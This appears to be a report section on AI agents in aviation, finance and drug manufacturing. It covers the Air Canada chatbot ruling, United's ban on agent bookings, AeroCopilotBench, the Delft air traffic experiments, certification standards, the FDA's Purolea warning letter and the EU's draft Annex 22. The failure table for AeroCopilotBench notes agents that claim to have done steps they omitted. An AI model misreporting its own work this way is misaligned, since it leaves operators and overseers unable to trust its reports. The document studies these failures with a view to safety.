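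Singapore was the most direct about scope. In November 2025, its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed AI risk guidelines that would apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover agents. It proposed to adjust its expectations to each firm's size and use of AI, as the OCC tells its examiners to do. But Singapore addressed its proposals to firms, whereas the OCC wrote its framework for examiners and does not expect banks to follow it.

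## Aviation

Aviation has some of the strictest software rules of any industry, but they apply mainly where a failure could endanger an aircraft. An airline can put a chatbot on its website without asking a safety regulator to certify it. Software that tells two aircraft how to avoid each other would need certification, even if it used the same language model as the chatbot.

| Use | What a mistake could cost | Where agents stood in 2026 |
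|---|---|---|
| Customer service | A wrong fare, refund or booking | In use |
| Ground operations and maintenance | A delay, or a missed defect | Early use and trials at airports, experiments in maintenance |
| Flight and air traffic control | A collision | Simulations |

CAPA's October 2026 industry analysis, *AI*, describes airlines moving from demonstrations to agents that act in booking, retailing and disruption handling. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats booking assistants as the simpler case and describes assistants for flight operations as proposals. Button reports in the magazine Aerospace America that language-model tools for the US managers who oversee national traffic flow are still in development.

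Britain's Project Bluebird planned a 2026 experiment in which an AI agent would receive live traffic data, according to Aerospace America. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how the project has tested agents against the training syllabus for human controllers. However, the agent in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) follows fixed rules, so its results do not apply to teams of language models.

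### Customer service and who answers for it

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims made after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

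The tribunal ruled for Moffatt in February 2024 and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had relied on its answer. The tribunal said the airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

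The ruling supports the view that a firm is responsible to its customers for the information its software gives them, although it does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

After customers began using their own AI agents, United Airlines announced on 11 November 2026 that it would block outside agents from booking flights for travellers. *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) describes this as the first such move by a US airline. The ban covers unauthorised agents on United's own platforms and those that come through travel agencies and price-comparison sites. United argued that customers who share their login could expose private information, and that an agent might buy something or spend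 air miles by mistake. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) also reports security risks, as well as possible breaches of federal rules.

United's example of a possible breach involves the requirement that passengers personally confirm that their bags contain no banned items, such as explosives. An agent can tick the box without having seen the bag, but the confirmation is useful only if it comes from someone who knows what is inside and can be held responsible for a false answer.

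This argument is strong for the baggage question but weaker for the rest of the booking, because an airline could let an agent choose and pay for a flight, then wait for the passenger to answer that question. Security is a better reason to block the whole booking, and it resembles the reason banks give for keeping outside agents out of customer accounts. Airlines also have a commercial interest in blocking agents, since CAPA expects them to compete over who controls the customer relationship when an AI does the shopping.

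Neither the Air Canada ruling nor United's ban involved a failure inside a team of agents. Suppose an airline has one agent look up the fare rules and another write the reply, and the second drops the words "before travel". The passenger could bring the same claim as Moffatt, and the airline would probably lose. But the airline could not use the Air Canada ruling to decide whether the writing agent, the handoff or the manager who approved the system was at fault. United's ban concerns agents outside the company, so it provides no evidence about how United's own agents would share work.

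### Maintenance

Most deployments across safety-critical fields use either a single assistant or one that delegates to other agents out of the user's sight, according to *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026). An engineer using the second kind might see one answer without knowing that it had passed through several handoffs.

Research on language models in aircraft maintenance has mostly tested one model at a time. *CAMB* (2025), for example, measures how well models handle civil aviation maintenance problems. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that counts the errors made when several agents share a maintenance job.

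The closest design to a multi-agent LLM system combines a language model with a classifier. In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), the classifier reads sensor data and ranks the likely faults. The language model then receives the ranking, a summary of the unusual readings and a description of how each fault develops. It writes a report with a diagnosis, the evidence, reasons for ruling out other faults and recommended repairs.

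If the classifier ranks the wrong fault first, the language model may write a convincing explanation of that fault, as the model in Wu's personal assistant turned an error message into news analysis. The instructions to compare the evidence and exclude other faults should catch some of these mistakes, but not those that depend on a reading missing from the summary. The engineer who signs for the repair should therefore see the original sensor data as well as the report.

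*Building Trust in the Skies* (Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which even models adapted to aviation had hallucination rates of 15% to 25% on technical questions. A second agent checking the answers would itself need the maintenance manual to catch an invented limit or regulation.

### AeroCopilotBench

It is easier to test whether a model can answer questions about aviation than whether it can carry out a procedure. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle emergencies in a simulated cockpit. Its 73 tasks are based on the official handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44, and include engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that will not extend.

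The model takes the role of the pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments and operates the aircraft's systems while another pilot flies. It can read instruments and set controls, but facts such as whether an engine is running change only when it has met the simulation's conditions. An electrical fire, for example, keeps burning until the model has taken the required steps, which include switching off the standby battery.

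To succeed, a run must meet every goal for the final state of the cockpit and break none of the task's safety conditions along the way. If s is the final state and τ is the trace, then

success = 1 if g(s) = 1 for every goal g and c(τ) = 1 for every safety condition c

and success is 0 otherwise. The 73 tasks have 259 safety conditions between them. Some forbid an action in particular circumstances, such as opening the cabin vents before a fire is out. Others forbid it throughout, such as shutting down the working engine after the other has failed. A third type requires an early action, such as setting the best gliding speed soon after the engine stops. A violation still counts if the model later reverses it, and the simulator does not warn the model when one occurs.

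Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models three times on each task, for 219 runs per model.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks with all three runs successful | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% |
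| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.2% | 8.2% | 85.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 86.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 81.3% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 2.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.7% | 5.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

Most failures were incomplete procedures. Of the 1,604 failed runs, 1,068 achieved all critical goals but left something else undone, and 516 missed at least one critical goal. Only 20 completed the task but broke a safety condition. A test that checked only whether the engine restarted or the fire went out would therefore have passed many runs that this test failed.

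In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to put out an electrical fire because it decided that the standby battery should probably stay in its normal position. It checked the warning panel five more times and saw the fire warning each time, but guessed that the light might stay on until somebody reset it. It then opened the vents, restored electrical power and ended the run with the fire still burning. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded on any electrical fire task, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 46.7% of its runs on these tasks.

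The researchers read all 557 failed runs of four models whose reasoning was visible: Qwen3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5 122B. They identified six types of failure, and a run could have more than one.

| Failure type | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent execution | Omits a step that it performs in another run, or undoes a correct setting, without giving a reason |
| Reasoned deviation | Gives a reason for an action that conflicts with the handbook |
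| Missing critical step | Never performs or mentions a required step in any run of that scenario |
| Acting against feedback | Sees that a condition is not met and carries on |
| Execution drift | Plans a step and omits it, or claims to have done it |
| Misreading | Misjudges an instrument, the affected engine or the instructions |

Inconsistent execution appeared in 54.4% of the failed runs and reasoned deviation in 39.1%. The two types probably need different remedies. A software-enforced checklist could catch a step that the model performs in some runs but omits in others. It would help less if the model could override the checklist whenever it generated a reason to.

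All four models opened the vents during a fire to clear the smoke, although the handbook says to wait until the fire is out. All four also left one set of avionics on during an electrical fault because pilots need to communicate and navigate, although the handbook says to switch that set off. Both choices sound sensible, so a second agent relying on the same general knowledge might approve them.

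Stronger models made fewer mistakes with no visible reason. The weakest of the four failed 526 goals or safety conditions this way, and the strongest failed 114. Failures with a visible reason persisted in stronger models and varied much less, from 117 to 164 per model. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of runs on the scenarios where models shared wrong reasons and in 80% of runs on a comparison set.

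The models had to recall the emergency checklists from memory, which a real crew would not rely on for a long procedure. The scores could therefore be much higher if the models could consult the handbook. The simulation also leaves out the other pilot's cross-checks, since that pilot gives one instruction and then stays silent.

AeroCopilotBench tests single agents and shows that a model can miss a step or explain away a warning even without a bad handoff from another agent. Adding a checking agent might reduce these failures or spread them, but the benchmark provides no evidence either way.

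### Teams that direct air traffic

*Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (Andriuškevičius and Sun, 2024) describes the clearest test of a team of agents. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, gave language-model agents 120 simulated conflicts in which two, three or four aircraft would collide unless somebody intervened.

The team's planner studied the traffic and wrote instructions in ordinary language. An executor turned these into simulator commands, and a verifier watched the result and wrote a new plan if a conflict remained. Some versions could also search a library of earlier conflicts and how agents had resolved them. A loss of separation occurs when aircraft come closer together than the rules allow.

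| Setup | Collisions | Losses of separation | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one agent | 4 | 4 | 112 |
| GPT-4o, one agent with library | 0 | 1 | 119 |
| GPT-4o, team | 4 | 0 | 116 |
| GPT-4o, team with library | 4 | 0 | 116 |
| Llama 3 70B, one agent | 13 | 45 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B, one agent with library | 6 | 23 | 91 |
| Llama 3 70B, team | 2 | 3 | 115 |
| Llama 3 70B, team with library | 2 | 3 | 115 |

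Using a team of agents cut unresolved conflicts from 58 to 5 for Llama, the weaker model. Andriuškevičius and Sun suggest that the team helped because Llama could process only about 8,000 tokens at once, and dividing the work left each agent with less text to process. GPT-4o did not have that limit. Its team had as many collisions as the single agent without the library, and a single agent with the library did best.

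Several failures occurred at handoffs between agents. In one GPT-4o run, the planner told two aircraft to maintain altitude and two to change it. The executor sent commands only for the changes. The plan was complete, but the executor had no instructions for handling "maintain". In another case, the verifier acted before an aircraft had finished a 4,000-foot altitude change, and its new plan sent two aircraft climbing towards each other. This was a harmful false alarm of the kind included in Dastidar's formula for a checked step.

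Other mistakes came from a single agent's reasoning. A Llama planner, for example, wrote that 500 feet of vertical separation was more than the required 2,000 feet. A simple program could have caught that error by comparing the two numbers.

Andriuškevičius and Sun changed the instructions and reran the unresolved conflicts. The GPT-4o team without the library resolved all four conflicts it had previously failed to resolve, while the GPT-4o team with the library still had one collision and one loss of separation. The planner in the team with the library had once given an instruction without a number, and the executor had skipped it. The Llama team without the library still failed four times, and all four failures were now collisions. The reruns excluded conflicts that the agents had already resolved, so they do not show whether the new instructions caused new failures.

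*Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents* (Xue, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a NASA project in which one agent chose a simulator command and another filled in details such as the flight name and altitude. With Qwen2.5 7B, the pair translated 71% of instructions correctly, compared with 43% for a single agent. With two other models, the pair scored 44% and 50%. The test did not include the planned verifier.

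A separate agent in the same project steered an aircraft around five others. It succeeded in 94.8% of 1,000 simulated flights, failing in 52, while a much simpler neural network succeeded in 96.1%. The paper's abstract gives the 96.1% figure for the agent, but the detailed results give it for the simpler network. The project has not yet connected this agent to the translators, so it has no error count for the complete team, in which the translators could still send the wrong command after the agent chose a safe turn.

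Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) describes a language model that chose whether each simulated delivery drone should speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Training the model on examples from a rule-based controller significantly reduced near collisions. A second training method improved coordination but was less reliable when the drones followed different policies. A company that tested only its own fleet could miss this problem, which might appear when its drones share the air with another company's.

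An agent can also carry its own errors from one reply into the next. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in 36 exchanges from a real flight around San Francisco Bay. In half of the tests, the conversation history contained the model's own earlier replies, and in the other half it contained the human controllers' replies instead.

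Under the most detailed instructions, performance collapsed as the model's own errors built up, but recovered when the true history was restored. In one example, a model had got into a pattern of answering "Roger" and failed to hand the flight off to the next control facility. Given the true history, it named the right facility and radio frequency. The pilot's lines were fixed, so the pilot could not question a bad reply as a real pilot might.

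### Certifying software that varies

Aircraft software has to meet standards that are hard to apply to multi-agent LLM systems. The main one is DO-178C, which European and US regulators accept as a way to show that airborne software is safe enough. A companion standard, DO-278A, covers ground systems such as those for air traffic control.

The process begins with what would happen if the software failed. The worse the effect, the more objectives the developer has to meet.

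| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The developer writes high-level requirements, breaks them into detailed ones and links each to the code and to tests. A reviewer can follow the links in either direction to find untested requirements or code that no requirement explains. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) gives an example with 32 detailed requirements. The developers used a formal modelling tool to check that these did not contradict one another, then tested them against the high-level requirements before anyone wrote code.

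According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under this standard. That record excludes crashes in which software correctly followed a bad requirement. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software responded to false readings from a single sensor by pushing the nose down, broadly as its designers had specified. The loan team made a similar mistake when every agent relied on the same payslip.

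Agents' outputs vary between runs, which makes it hard to link a requirement to a test. In AeroCopilotBench, 268 of the 876 model-task combinations had both successes and failures across three runs. Passing a test once would therefore not show that the agent meets the requirement.

Testing alone cannot practically show that a system is safe enough for the highest-risk aviation functions. *Bounding the Black Box* gives the limit for flight control as one failure per billion hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing a rate below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Developers of conventional software also rely on examining the design, but nobody can identify requirements by inspecting a language model's weights.

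Handoffs between agents are also hard to test when they vary. For software at the more critical levels, DO-178C requires developers to test how components pass data and control to one another. In the Delft team, the planner could phrase the same instruction in many ways, and the executor had to interpret each one. If an orchestrator also chose which agents to call, the connections between agents would change from run to run. A fixed message format and a fixed order of work would make these tests possible but would remove some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

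A developer could instead put a simple, certified program between the agents and the aircraft. It might reject any command that would bring two aircraft closer than 2,000 feet vertically, unless they were far enough apart horizontally. This would have caught the planner's arithmetic error, but not the executor's failure to send a command. A bank can usually hold a doubtful payment, but aircraft keep moving while the software waits, so the program would also have to monitor the traffic and have a safe action of its own ready.

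*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single method sufficient for machine learning at every level of risk. Formal proofs, monitoring during use and limits on the design each cover only some of the objectives. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that researchers are producing safeguards for language-model agents faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them.

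### What the regulators have proposed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in turning its ideas into detailed guidance.

| Date | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | EASA concept paper on machine learning, second issue | Guidance, not binding |
| Summer 2024 | FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Statement of approach, not a rule |
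| November 2025 | EASA proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07 | Draft, open for comment until February 2026 |

EASA's concept paper classifies systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as part of a team, and Level 3 systems act with much more autonomy. Its guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. A planner that suggests a turn to a human controller could be Level 1, but the Delft team of agents, which resolved conflicts without human help, would probably be Level 3.

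EASA's November 2025 proposal was its first step from guidance towards formal rules on AI, and was partly meant to fit the EU AI Act. As with the OCC's framework, rating each agent separately could hide a risk, for example if one agent's weather summary leads another to redirect a flight without asking anyone.

The FAA's roadmap favours gradual adoption, starting where the risks are lower and building on existing safety methods. It also distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use. A system that keeps learning may change after developers have tested it for release.

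A multi-agent system can change its behavior even when its models stay the same. In Andriuškevičius and Sun's experiment at Delft, the models were fixed, but the system could add new cases to its library, and later agents could follow them. Llama agents sometimes copied an old solution without considering the current traffic and created a new conflict. An airline or air traffic service that certified only the models would miss this kind of change, so it would also need to control what enters the library and retest the whole system when the contents change.

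## Drug and factory production

Drug makers, like developers of aircraft software, have to prove that a process works before anyone relies on it, and then control every change. In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned a small company that had used AI agents to write the documents this proof depends on. Evidence about teams of agents that run production is much more limited, and most of it comes from simulated factories.

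### The Purolea warning letter

FDA inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, in October 2025. The FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), lists the violations they found. If a firm does not correct such violations, the agency can seize its products or ask a court to stop it making them.

The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents wrote product specifications, which set the limits a drug must meet. They also wrote procedures and master production records, which contain the instructions for making a batch. The company did not properly check that these documents were accurate and met the rules.

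That review is the job of the quality unit, the person or group in a drug company with authority to approve or reject ingredients, procedures and finished drugs. Because this unit is separate, the staff who need to ship a batch on time do not decide whether it is good enough.

Purolea had also sold drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a process reliably makes a good product. A tablet maker might produce several full-size batches, test samples from the start, middle and end of each, and keep monitoring later batches. Testing finished tablets is not enough, because the maker can test only a few. If 1% of the tablets in a batch contain the wrong dose, a random sample of 30 will include none of them about 74% of the time. When inspectors pointed out the missing validation, the company said it had not known validation was required because the AI agent had never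 mentioned it.

| Rule cited (21 CFR) | What it covers | What the FDA found |
|---|---|---|
| 211.22(c) | The quality unit's approval of procedures and specifications | The company did not adequately review documents written by AI |
| 211.22(a) | The quality unit's review of production records | It did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release |
| 211.100 | Production and process controls | The company distributed drugs without validating the process |
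| 211.165(b) | Tests of each batch for harmful microbes | It released products without these tests |
| 211.84(d) | Tests of ingredients | It relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable |

AI was only one of the company's problems. The inspectors also found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and the company was selling unapproved treatments for shingles and genital herpes. A company that skipped microbial tests might well have written poor procedures without AI, so the case is weak evidence about how much harm the agents did.

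The letter is also weak evidence about multi-agent systems. It mentions "AI agents" in one place and "the AI agent" in another, and the FDA redacted some of the words next to both phrases. It doesn't establish whether the agents worked together or whether they took actions through software tools, so they may have been ordinary chatbots.

This failure could easily occur in a team of agents. A second agent could have compared Purolea's procedures with its specifications, found them consistent, and still missed the lack of process validation. To notice this, it would have needed a list of legal requirements from a source other than the first agent.

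By the time of the letter, Purolea had stopped making drugs. The FDA still gave it 15 working days to respond, because unexpired products remained on the market. Purolea had to list the drugs it had discontinued, explain how it would check those already sold, and promise to notify the agency before restarting. If it resumes production, the FDA recommends that it have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation before it tries to resolve its compliance status. If it also uses AI for compliance work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear everything the AI produces or recommends.

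Purolea blamed the agent for missing the validation requirement, but Pharmaceutical Technology's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) points out that the failure to validate was still a violation. Under the FDA's letter, the company is also responsible for the quality of its drugs regardless of any agreement with a contract manufacturer. The FDA was not discussing AI suppliers there, but the same reasoning would leave a drug maker little room to blame one.

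This was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). An attorney quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) said the letter does not mean the agency opposes AI. The letter supports that reading because it sets a condition for using AI instead of forbidding it.

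### Production records and signatures

American drug companies keep two main kinds of production record. The master production record contains the production instructions. One person prepares and signs it, and a second person independently checks and signs it. The company then creates a record for each batch, which reproduces those instructions and documents what happened at each significant step, including the materials, weights, test results, and who did and checked the work.

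The quality unit reviews the batch record before it releases the drug. If it finds an unexplained discrepancy, the company must investigate that batch and any others that may have the same problem. The company must keep the record for at least a year after the batch expires. For electronic records, FDA rules also require a time-stamped audit trail that shows who changed an entry and keeps the earlier value visible. In the EU, a specialist called a Qualified Person certifies each batch before sale.

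An agent can help to find errors in these records, but the rules require two people to sign the master production record, and an agent's "pass" cannot replace the second signature. An undetected mistake in the master record would also spread furthest. If an agent enters a wrong limit there and the factory makes 40 batches from it, all 40 batch records will contain the same wrong limit, so comparing them with one another will not reveal the error.

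For documents drafted with AI, BioPharm International (2026) recommends controlled source material, review by qualified people, approval by the quality unit, a version history, and evidence that somebody checked the final record before use. A company with several agents should also keep a record of what each agent received, because the version history might show that an agent changed a limit on 3 March but not that another agent had given it an out-of-date document.

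### The EU's draft Annex 22

European regulators have proposed a stricter safeguard than human review. Between July and October 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a new annex to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. *Annex 22* covers AI models that learn from data when drug makers use them in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

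The draft allows only models with deterministic output in these applications, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. For example, a camera system that inspects vials for cracks would always return the same result for the same photograph. A language model is usually probabilistic because it picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it may describe the same production problem differently on two runs.

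Unless someone changes a deterministic model, it will classify a photograph in use exactly as it did in testing. It may still be inaccurate, since the camera system could miss the same crack every time. The draft also excludes models that keep learning during use.

Under the draft, language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft excludes them by name, so turning off a model's randomness would not obviously exempt it. Drug makers could still use language models for non-critical work if qualified people were responsible for checking that the outputs were suitable.

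The draft never uses the word "agent", as Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out. An agent built on a language model would still fall under the exclusion. Drapeau also argues that the draft's other controls would be hard to apply to language models even without the exclusion:

| Control in the draft | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|
| Test data must be independent of training data | The company cannot inspect what the developer used for training |
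| The system records which features led to a decision | The model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer |
| The model flags cases when its confidence is low | A model can consider false text highly probable |
| The company controls changes to the model | A vendor may change the model or its hidden instructions |
| The model performs at least as well as the process it replaces | Few companies have measured how often their staff make mistakes |

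A drug company could use its confidential batch records as fairly independent tests, because a model's developer is unlikely to have trained on them. The company could also run an open-weight model on its own computers to prevent unannounced changes to it. Neither step would solve the confidence problem, which also appeared in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied.

Drug makers have objected to the ban on critical uses. The engineering society ISPE asked regulators to allow advanced models for such uses. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) describes a February meeting at which industry associations made a similar request for language models, under a robust risk-based framework. Drapeau points out that the industry already validates variable processes, such as tests that use living cells to measure a drug's potency.

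That is a good argument against requiring identical outputs. However, a laboratory can measure how much its results vary by testing the same reference sample many times. A language model's errors depend on what it reads, so its record on 100 ordinary batches may be little help in predicting its errors on an unusual one. The regulators would need a way to define which inputs the evidence covers.

EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to discuss this. According to EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing language models. EMA asked experts how well guardrails (controls around a model) can stop invented data, what should happen when guardrails fail, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for these models whatever the safeguards. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists industry association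 representatives as presenters for all six topics. Regulators should therefore seek evidence from other sources too, although the annex's drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. It had drawn about 1,300 comments. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the Commission a final text. Until the Commission publishes a final text, the proposed exclusion of language models may still change.

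### When one agent drafts a batch record and another checks it

Suppose a tablet maker learns that its drug breaks down in heat and lowers the maximum drying temperature from 65°C to 60°C. A drafting agent prepares the record for the next batch but retrieves the old instructions. It enters 65°C as the limit, reads 63°C from the dryer's log, and writes "within limits". A checking agent compares the draft with the log and the same old instructions, and passes it. The human reviewer sees a temperature below the stated limit, and the company releases tablets that may lose strength before their expiry date.

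The decision on whether the company can sell the tablets depends partly on the batch record, so this use looks critical. The draft annex would therefore exclude both agents. Replacing the checking agent with a deterministic program would probably not make the chain acceptable, because the drafting agent's variable text would still enter the record.

The company might argue that the agents have no direct impact on the product because a person makes the final decision. That argument would be stronger if the reviewer compared every value with the dryer's log and the current instructions. If the reviewer mostly read the agents' draft, an inspector could reasonably say that the agents had determined what the reviewer knew. The draft annex does not define "direct impact" precisely enough to settle every such case.

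Under the draft, a company that tests a model less because a person will check its output must describe that person's responsibility and monitor their performance, as it would for any manual process. It must also keep records of the reviews, and the reviewer may need to check every output. These provisions were written for the models that the annex permits, but they would also be useful for language models in non-critical work.

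The tablet maker could test its reviewers by adding known errors to draft records. If a reviewer catches all 30 errors in a test, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require the reviewer to catch about 300 errors without missing any. The test should include records based on old instructions, since a reviewer who is good at spotting missing signatures may not notice that a record follows old instructions.

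Reviewing records one at a time can also miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the seriousness of production problems at a drug company. Each rating looked plausible, and the quality team approved it. A review of several months of ratings showed that problems at a packaging site never scored above medium, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a factory making sterile products, and it gave the packaging site's reports low scores when they lacked words such as "sterile".

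A checking agent that reviewed one report at a time could easily have approved the same ratings. The company found the error by comparing sites, and now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site not covered by its training data.

The safest design for the batch record would have ordinary software copy the current limits and the dryer's readings, then compare them. An agent could draft a description of an unexpected delay for a person to check against the original records. The two agents would have less to do, but neither would make the decision about the temperature.

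### Teams of agents in simulated factories

In a few published experiments in other industries, several language-model agents plan or control production. The clearest comparison is in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), by Köhle, Anicic and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. They simulated a small factory with six modules around a conveyor belt, which places wooden blocks on plates, inspects them, and delivers the finished products.

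The researchers tested three structures, all with the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. In the first, a single agent controlled everything. In the second, each of the six modules had an agent that passed plates and messages to its neighbours. In the third, an orchestrator ran the conveyor and told the six module agents what to do. The researchers set nine tasks and ran each ten times.

| Structure | Average success rate |
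|---|---|
| One agent | 93% |
| Six agents without an orchestrator | 93% |
| Orchestrator with six agents | 87% |

The gap between 93% and 87% is about six runs out of 90, so it does not show that orchestrators are worse in general. The orchestrator was also the only structure that succeeded in all ten runs when part of the conveyor failed silently. The conveyor's software reported that it had moved a plate, but the plate had not moved. The orchestrator noticed the discrepancy and sent plates around the blocked section, probably because it could see the whole factory.

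The agents had substantial help from ordinary software. One program tracked the plates and gave every agent an updated account of the factory before each decision. Another removed physically impossible actions, such as inspecting a plate before loading it. A real factory would need sensors to provide the same information. If its tracking program relied only on the conveyor's report and that report was wrong, every agent would receive the same false information, so adding a second agent would not make the fault easier to detect.

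*Factory-simulator* (2026) describes a test of planning rather than machine control. In November 2026, a planner, a procurement agent and a reviewer, all using GPT-6.1 Terra, ran simulated companies in three runs of 52 periods and one of three periods. The reviewer could ask for changes before a decision took effect.

All the periods finished, and checks on materials and money found no discrepancies, but the agents still served customers badly in one run. They shipped only 21.71% of the ordered units on time, while a reference method based on mathematical optimisation shipped 65.85%. Across all four runs, the reviewer requested only six additional revisions.

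One run also ended with a profit but negative cash, because customers still owed the company about 212,000 in the simulation's currency. In another, the company exceeded its credit limit, which blocked new purchases but not every other payment. A reviewer that looked only at profit would miss both problems.

The test does not show that poor communication between the agents caused the late deliveries, because it had no single-agent system for comparison and its delivery figures come from only one of four runs. The model also ran at a low reasoning setting. A company could still use the result as a reason to compare its agents with the planning software it already uses.

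In maintenance, *AssetOpsBench* (2025) provides 141 expert-written scenarios and specialised agents for industrial equipment. Its data include 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that GPT-4 chose which specialised agent to call and completed 91 of 139 tasks, or about 65%. The newer GPT-4.1 did about as well.

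Most failures involved counting across documents, combining data from several sources, or working out how pieces of equipment were connected. For example, an agent might find a fault in a pump but miss the work order for the motor that drives it. The paper argues for storing those connections explicitly, which should help if agents fail because they cannot find them. Both models are now old, so 65% may not be the limit of what agents can do.

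More detailed evidence about errors comes from agents working alone. Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, tested six models on data from ultrasonic welding, which manufacturers use to join parts of battery packs. The researchers, from the University of Michigan and General Motors, gave each agent tools that estimated the condition of the welding equipment and the metal surface. The agent had to answer questions about groups of welds, such as which one showed the most tool wear.

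Each model made 18 attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 answered every question correctly, while o4-mini got 17 right, GPT-4.1 mini got 12 and GPT-4.1 got 7. In a separate audit of 72 attempts, all 15 failures came from how the agents used the tools. Some agents skipped welds, and others invented inputs for a tool that took none, then answered despite the error messages.

In another failure, agents loaded all the welds at once and then gave the first one listed as their answer. The tools read only the most recently loaded weld, so an agent that did this could get the same reading for every weld. For some questions, agents were instructed to break ties by choosing the first weld listed, which probably explains their answer. The tools worked as designed, but the agents attributed the readings to the wrong welds.

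An agent could also reach a correct answer without completing the check. All 18 attempts to count the uncertain tool readings correctly answered zero, but an agent that checked one weld and ignored the other seven would have given the same answer. Ajenifujah and colleagues therefore recommend examining the trace as well as the answer.

The researchers marked each answer against the output of the monitoring software, so even a perfect score would not show that the welds were good. On types of weld it had not been trained on, the software identified the metal's surface condition correctly only 56.8% of the time. In a multi-agent system, one agent could pass on the software's reading accurately, and a later agent could treat it as a fact about the weld.

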